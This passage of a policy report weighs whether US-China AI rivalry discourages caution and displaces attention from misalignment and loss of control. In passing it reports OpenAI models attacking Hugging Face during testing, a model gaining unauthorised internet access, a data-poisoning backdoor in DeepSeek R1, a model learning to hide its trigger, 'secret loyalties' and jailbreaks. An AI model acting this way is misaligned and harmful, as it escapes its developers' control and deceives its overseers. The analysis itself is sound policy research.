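The outcome in this model also depends on trust, which means the belief that the rival would stop under some circumstances. When trust is low enough, rational play always ends in disaster, even if both companies would have preferred to stop together. Fudenberg and Koh note that their companies could also stand for countries such as the United States and China. Read that way, their result supports the critics better than the 2013 model does, because a mistaken belief that China would never slow down could keep Americans racing.

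The two models reach different conclusions about information because they consider different kinds. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, which makes the race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn whether a rival has stopped, which generally helps. This can backfire at middling levels of trust, since a company that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first. An agreement with China might therefore be safer if inspectors checked whether certain work had stopped and revealed as little as possible about how good each side's AI models were.

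Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to slow anyone down. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe, because they would lose so much by coming second. All these models derive their results from assumptions, and they cannot measure how much Beijing or Washington fears coming second, which is largely what the argument over race talk is about.

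### Whether a lead buys caution

Amodei has tried harder than most advocates of a lead over China to explain how developers would use it. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he agreed that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies, calling the argument "absolutely correct". By September 2026 he wanted the companies to slow down anyway, partly because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a more capable but equally badly behaved group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

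Amodei proposed to limit the slowdown to the length of the American lead over China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes his reason, which was that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would "pull ahead" and could then dominate democracies militarily. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that such language inflames relations with the country whose cooperation he most needs.

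Amodei's plan also leaves too little time for safety work. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Chinese models are only about half a year behind, so his own rule would allow only about six extra months. The rest would have to come from a longer lead, which is why he wants tighter chip controls, or from an agreement with Beijing. He wants both, but the Chinese reaction suggests that pursuing the controls makes an agreement harder to reach.

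Amodei's fear that China would pull ahead is hard to reconcile with another claim that advocates of a lead make. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House technology adviser, told a Senate committee that distillation helps Chinese laboratories stay "right on our heels" despite having less computing power (Chhabra, 2025). A company that relies on copying can catch up with an American developer that has stopped, but it can't overtake that developer, because there is no better model to copy. The more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the less likely China is to pull ahead during an American slowdown. If it depends on distillation only a little, as Lambert thinks, Amodei's fear is more reasonable, but cracking down on distillation would do less to protect the lead.

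In Armstrong and colleagues' model, how cautious the leading team can be depends on its lead over the next best team, whichever team that is. OpenAI's closest rivals are American, so if Chinese developers fell two years behind, OpenAI would still have to worry about Anthropic and Google. A national lead could allow the American companies to be more cautious only if they agreed to share it.

Amodei recognises this, and his plan includes common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies. He and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in January that they would prefer a pause if everyone else paused too. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks companies would first have to agree on what slowing down means and how to verify it. The government would then have to remove legal obstacles to coordination, which competition law may forbid, and impose the agreement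 on any company that refused to join. Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that whoever wins AI wins.

Anthropic's own behaviour also raises doubts. In November, Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices but "also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He may be wrong about what caution requires, but he knew both of these leading companies from the inside and didn't think that being ahead had made either careful enough.

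### Slowing down in practice

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In the same month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

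This is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument, in which rivalry leaves companies no room for caution. It also counts against a literal reading of the 2013 model, in which a developer with no lead and any enmity toward its rivals takes no safety precautions. OpenAI stopped even though it had little or no lead over its nearest rival, since Anthropic was at least level with it at the time.

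OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that a lead allows caution. They lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of a six-month lead over China, and the one in August covered only part of the company's work. The lead may have made it easier for OpenAI to accept the delay. But the company had just been through the Hugging Face attack and was facing intense public scrutiny, and either could explain the pauses without the lead. The delays were also short enough that OpenAI could release GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

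The government's conduct was more mixed. On 29 September, Trump brought technology executives to the White House for an accord on AI, which the leaders of six large companies signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei says the accord also encouraged companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, which would make it easier to check whether anyone had slowed down.

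Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though he had made progress with Xi at their summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Yet the White House had just taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Race talk had evidently not ruled out all contact, though a hotline doesn't require either government to slow down.

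A clearer test would come if a Chinese developer caught up with the best American ones. If Anthropic is right that a close race discourages caution, American companies should then become less willing to pause after a serious incident. If OpenAI still paused for as long as it did in September, that would suggest its caution had never depended much on the American lead over China.

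## Whether misalignment and loss of control lost attention

Rivalry with China may affect which dangers U.S. officials look for, as well as how carefully companies build AI. Some critics think officials and analysts concentrated on China and neglected misalignment and loss of control, which would threaten Americans even if China had no AI companies.

### What would count as displacement

Displacement here means that people paid less attention to misalignment and loss of control than they would have if nobody had framed AI as a contest with China. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that framing, so the evidence has to be indirect. Omissions are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are worth very little, since a paper on Chinese hacking may leave out loss of control simply because it covers a different subject.

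Better evidence would be a fall in attention after the China framing took hold, a difference in attention between institutions that use the framing and similar ones that don't, or statements from the people who choose the subjects of hearings and reports. Even this evidence can be misleading. For example, Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 wanting less regulation of AI, partly for reasons unrelated to China, so either the China framing or those other reasons could have caused a fall in attention that year.

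Attention to loss of control can also rise while its share of the attention to AI falls. Suppose Congress holds ten hearings on AI in a year and members bring up loss of control at three of them. Worry about China then raises the number of hearings to thirty, and loss of control comes up at five. Its share has fallen from 30% to 17%, but members bring it up at two more hearings than before. That isn't displacement in the sense used here, though it might look like it to someone who attended only the hearings on China.

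### Eight texts on the Chinese threat

This report has already discussed six of the eight texts in the table below in connection with hacking, theft or the American lead. The other two come from the think tank CNAS. *Red Lines* (2026) assesses the dangers of AI systems from seven Chinese developers, and Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) discusses the moral and political stakes of the competition, including catastrophic risks. The eight texts are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common any omission is.

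| Text | On misalignment or loss of control | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Lohn, testimony | No mention | Mandatory security standards for large AI developers; assurances of security before public support |
| Lin, testimony | No mention | Constant offensive pressure on Chinese hackers; controls on sensitive data; stronger telephone networks |
| Mahmood, testimony | Discusses disloyal models, but only as the result of Chinese sabotage | Security standards; whistleblower protection; more money for government AI testing |
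| CNAS, *Adversarial Distillation* | No mention | Shared detection of distillers; sanctions; chip controls |
| CNAS, *Red Lines* | Mentions uncontrolled autonomous behaviour but leaves it mostly to other researchers | Fast public assessments of Chinese models; classified testing; monthly meetings with allies |
| Ferren and colleagues, *The Cyber Gap* | No mention in the executive summary | Better detection; offensive operations; secure products; more federal capacity |
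| Anthropic, *2028* | Names neither, but argues that a close race discourages safety measures | Tighter chip controls; action against distillation; exports of American AI |
| Drexel, *Promethean Rivalry* | Names loss of control, but considers the American focus on catastrophic risk counterproductive | The largest possible lead; less public emphasis on risk; discreet diplomacy on AI safety |

Lin's silence means very little, because he was writing about hackers and the data they collect. Silence means more in the three texts that discuss AI systems building their own successors. People who fear losing control of AI worry a great deal about this process, because each generation could be harder to check than the last. Lohn told the commission that American companies want AI that can improve itself and produce "runaway advantages" in profit, security or wellbeing. CNAS notes that MiniMax claims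 its M2.7 model helped with its own training, and warns that Chinese developers are locking in gains just as AI may begin to speed up AI research. Anthropic expects models to help build later models and concludes that an advantage in chips will turn into a lasting lead. None of the three mentions that people might lose control of the process.

This is the best evidence in the eight texts that concern about China drew attention away from misalignment and loss of control, but Anthropic's conduct soon afterwards weakens it. The company published *2028* on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Xi in Beijing. A few weeks later it warned that the point at which AI can build itself "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Cilluffo's *Closing the frontier AI gap*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic also proposed a global agreement on how to slow development.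 So Anthropic first described self-improving AI as a source of American advantage and then as a reason to consider slowing down.

Anthropic's leaders had clearly not forgotten the danger of loss of control when they published the May essay, but they left it out of a document meant to persuade Washington to stay ahead of China. Writers often choose arguments to suit their readers, so an omission from one document is weak evidence of what an organisation believes. Still, an official who read only the essay would have learned nothing about loss of control, and many officials probably read more about China than about alignment research.

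The two texts that compare Chinese and American models on safety mostly report how often the models follow malicious instructions. Anthropic cites a government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CNAS reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. These are serious failures, but in each case the model is doing what somebody told it to do. A misaligned model does something its developers never wanted, perhaps without any request, and it could do so even if it refused every malicious request. These figures therefore don't show that American models are less likely to be misaligned.

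Mahmood comes closer to addressing misalignment. In 2025 a lone Western researcher planted text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and he could then use a hidden trigger to bypass the model's safeguards. Mahmood fears that Chinese intelligence could do much worse to an American model, for instance by giving it a "secret loyalty" that made it serve China in many situations without a trigger. Such a model would be misaligned, regardless of who gave it its aims, because its developers did not intend them. Mahmood also cites an experiment in which training meant to remove a hidden trigger sometimes taught the model to conceal it.

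Research on finding planted loyalties would probably also help find aims that arose by accident. But most of Mahmood's proposals are meant to find spies and security holes. He wants the National Security Agency to test how well companies' data, staff and computers would resist foreign intelligence. A company could do very well on that test and still produce a misaligned model through ordinary training.

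### What the think tanks want attention to move to

Of the texts in this group, the two remaining ones come closest to testimony from people who try to set agendas. Drexel wants American diplomats to talk less about risk. He says developing countries fear safety rules will keep them from benefiting from AI, and that China encourages this fear to America's disadvantage. He also thinks China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, so spreading American AI might do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing.

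In *Red Lines*, CNAS criticises the Western AI community's "fixation on U.S. frontier systems", which it believes has exaggerated the risks of American technology and spared Chinese developers scrutiny. It accepts that safety researchers have done valuable work on misuse and loss of control, but says they "ignored geopolitical imperatives". It also says that people who favour cooperating with Beijing on shared risks are wilfully ignorant of how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI safety.

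Critics can fairly cite both texts as examples of what the China framing encourages. But the texts are also evidence that attention had not yet moved, because nobody would complain in June 2026 of a fixation on American models if researchers and regulators had already turned to Chinese ones. The complaint may be exaggerated, since specialists tend to think that others neglect their subject, but people who study loss of control have the same bias.

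CNAS has not dropped the subject either. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project covers risks including misalignment, loss of control, and competition between the United States and China. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), also from CNAS, is subtitled "Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership". The subtitle presents caution as a means of leading, which probably makes it easier to win support for caution in Washington.

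Specialisation may explain why the distillation report omits loss of control. CNAS says that the people who work on chip controls, on exports of American technology and on AI safety "rarely engage one another". If so, an official who asks for a report on China will get one that omits loss of control, even from a think tank that studies both. An indifferent funder is a less likely explanation, because Coefficient Giving, a foundation that helped pay for the distillation report, has long worried about AI catastrophes.

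### Loss of control in Congress

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that many American policymakers and experts recognised that AI could bring extreme risks, both from malicious use and from loss of control. Policymakers had also begun to discuss artificial general intelligence and wanted to learn how likely its dangers were.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines congressional hearings from roughly the same period, the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. It argues that "AI nationalism", which ties AI to American business, innovation and democracy, leaves less room for criticism. This is the process that critics of the China framing have in mind. But the study is mainly about the harm AI already does, and it objects that speculative claims about the future draw attention away from this harm. Loss of control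 is largely a claim about the future, so the study is poor evidence that nationalism drew attention away from that risk in particular. If anything, the two papers together suggest that lawmakers in those years could hear nationalist arguments and still take loss of control seriously.

The best test of the displacement claim is a hearing that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held on 25 June 2025, because displacement was about as likely there as in any setting. The hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) announced that members would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI.

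Yet the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about strategic surprise from AI that automates research. *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence that Congress had ever held. The post complains of "way too much obsession" with beating China, but calls the hearing progress. Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the three witnesses, made two main points in his prepared remarks, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025). He said that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right.

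Nimitz Tech's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a newsletter that summarises hearings, instead reported a repeated emphasis on electricity and computing power. Both accounts can be accurate, so a count of "attention" could depend on who does the counting.

The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists sixteen members present. The China framing brought them to a discussion where they heard about loss of control, which counts against the idea that talk of China always prevents discussion of that risk. Nobody knows whether as many would have come to a hearing on misalignment alone.

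Mahmood testified to the same committee ten months later and discussed disloyal models only as a Chinese plot. The two hearings make a poor before-and-after comparison because the later one was about theft, and Krishnamoorthi was no longer the senior Democrat by then, so a change of personnel could explain much of the difference. A fair comparison would count how often members raised loss of control across many hearings, with and without China in the title, and account for who was on each committee. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

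The critics can make a better argument from Congress's votes. The bills on rented chips and distillation both won overwhelming support in the House or its committees, but neither would make American companies check whether their own models stay under control. Members of both parties can agree to keep technology from China. Rules on misalignment, however, would fall on American companies, and many members would oppose them even if China were not a rival. It is therefore hard to say how many votes such rules have lost because of the China framing, if any.

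### Competition for the government's testers

Discussion can take on a new subject more easily than a small office can. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it promoted as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The new name suggests less interest in safety, though the office still tests models.

CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time staff and had received $30 million since 2023 as of April 2026, according to Mahmood. Two government documents from the summer of 2025 gave it at least 21 tasks. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of their release. By June 2026 the department had published three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model came out.

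If the seven Chinese developers that CNAS follows each released four important systems a year, the department would have to complete 28 assessments a year. Four is a guess, but any similar number would take up much of such a small office's time. Staff can't spend that time looking for signs of misalignment in American models. If displacement has happened anywhere in government, CAISI is a likely place, though nobody has published figures on how it divides its time.

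The China argument could also bring CAISI more money. Mahmood uses the Chinese threat to argue for giving it $50 million to $100 million a year, and even the lower figure is more than it had received in its whole existence. People who worry about loss of control would have good reason to support that request, but they would also have to make sure some of the money paid for misalignment tests.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

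The main evidence against the view that misalignment and loss of control lost attention comes from events after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The White House had been cutting back regulation, but Mythos forced it to take risk more seriously, a change that Matthew Ferren's Council on Foreign Relations article calls a "remarkable about-face".

In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the best American models up to 30 days before release. But in mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, notes that the order disclaims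 any licensing requirement but considers the result a licensing system in practice.

Many people who fear loss of control want the government to be able to examine powerful models before their release and block them if necessary. Worry about hacking brought the United States much closer to this in a few months, under a president who opposes slowing AI down. Worry about misalignment alone had not achieved as much. Rivalry with China contributed to the change, since the White House wanted Americans to fix their software before adversaries had similar tools.

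It's less clear how much these powers do about misalignment. Tests for dangerous abilities measure what a model can do when told to, but tests for misalignment have to measure what it does without being told, when told not to, or when it appears to believe nobody is watching. Imagine two models that can both break into Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network. One breaks into networks only when asked, while the other also does so during unrelated work because it helps finish a task. They would get the same score for ability, although the second is far more dangerous to its own developer.

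The public reasons for the June measures concern hacking ability and access. CSIS describes the order as a first step toward shared cybersecurity guidelines. The government reportedly acted against Anthropic over unauthorised access and weak safeguards. Barring foreign nationals doesn't make a model behave better for Americans, and it may have interrupted safety research.

The framework could still include tests for misalignment, but as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Until officials say what they test for, outsiders cannot tell whether the government looks for misalignment or only for dangerous abilities.

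A check shortly before release would also come too late for some of the danger, because developers can lose control of a model as soon as they start running it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, and the research model that prompted the September pause was not on sale either. A check before release makes sense against hackers, who mostly get to use a model after it is released. In the clearest case so far of a misalignment test stopping a release, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without a government order.

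Even so, people worried about loss of control are better off with the June order than without it. Officials who already receive models early could add tests for misalignment and ask for access sooner, which would be easier than persuading companies to hand over unreleased models for the first time. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the government has used its power over releases abruptly. Ferren wants officials and companies to make decisions about releases together, openly and consistently.

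### Talks with China

Contact with Beijing grew in 2026 even as the rivalry continued. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China as well as the hotline for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, when Washington tightened its rule on rented chips, Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

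Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The agreement also deals with only part of the problem, because a general could approve every strike an AI system proposed with no way to notice that the system had aims of its own.

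China's phrase is broader, and Chinese experts had been writing about the subject before the summit. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a Chinese plan for technical standards that reveals growing concern about loss of control. CNAS is suspicious of such language. It notes that a 2025 Chinese safety framework counts "challenges to existing social order" among the risks of AI, and argues that Beijing's rules exist to keep the party in power.

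Both can be right. CNAS itself describes a party that tolerates no independent centre of power, and such a party has an obvious reason to fear an AI system it can't correct or stop. Beijing may want to control both its citizens and its AI systems, and American negotiators need to share only the second aim.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) took a similar approach to finding subjects for talks. It compared 44 American and Chinese documents, rated how far the two countries agreed on each risk, and discussed only the risks with moderate or strong agreement. That's a sensible way to choose the first topics, but it would tend to leave out any danger that one side had neglected, however serious.

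Drexel predicted in 2025 that substantive cooperation with China on catastrophic risks was unlikely, and nothing yet proves him wrong. The two governments have agreed to talk, but they have announced no limit on what either may build. Anthropic thinks safety talks go best when the United States is far ahead. The September and November talks began when the United States was only some months ahead, so they evidently did not need a long lead to start, though one might still help to get a better agreement.

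Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown and the talks between Trump and Xi show that people can compete with China and worry about loss of control at the same time, but loss of control may still get less attention than it would without the rivalry. The incident hotline could bring it more attention, depending on what the two governments agree to report. They might include both a Chinese break-in at an American water utility and an AI system that its developer can't stop, and Beijing would presumably find the AI system much easier to discuss.
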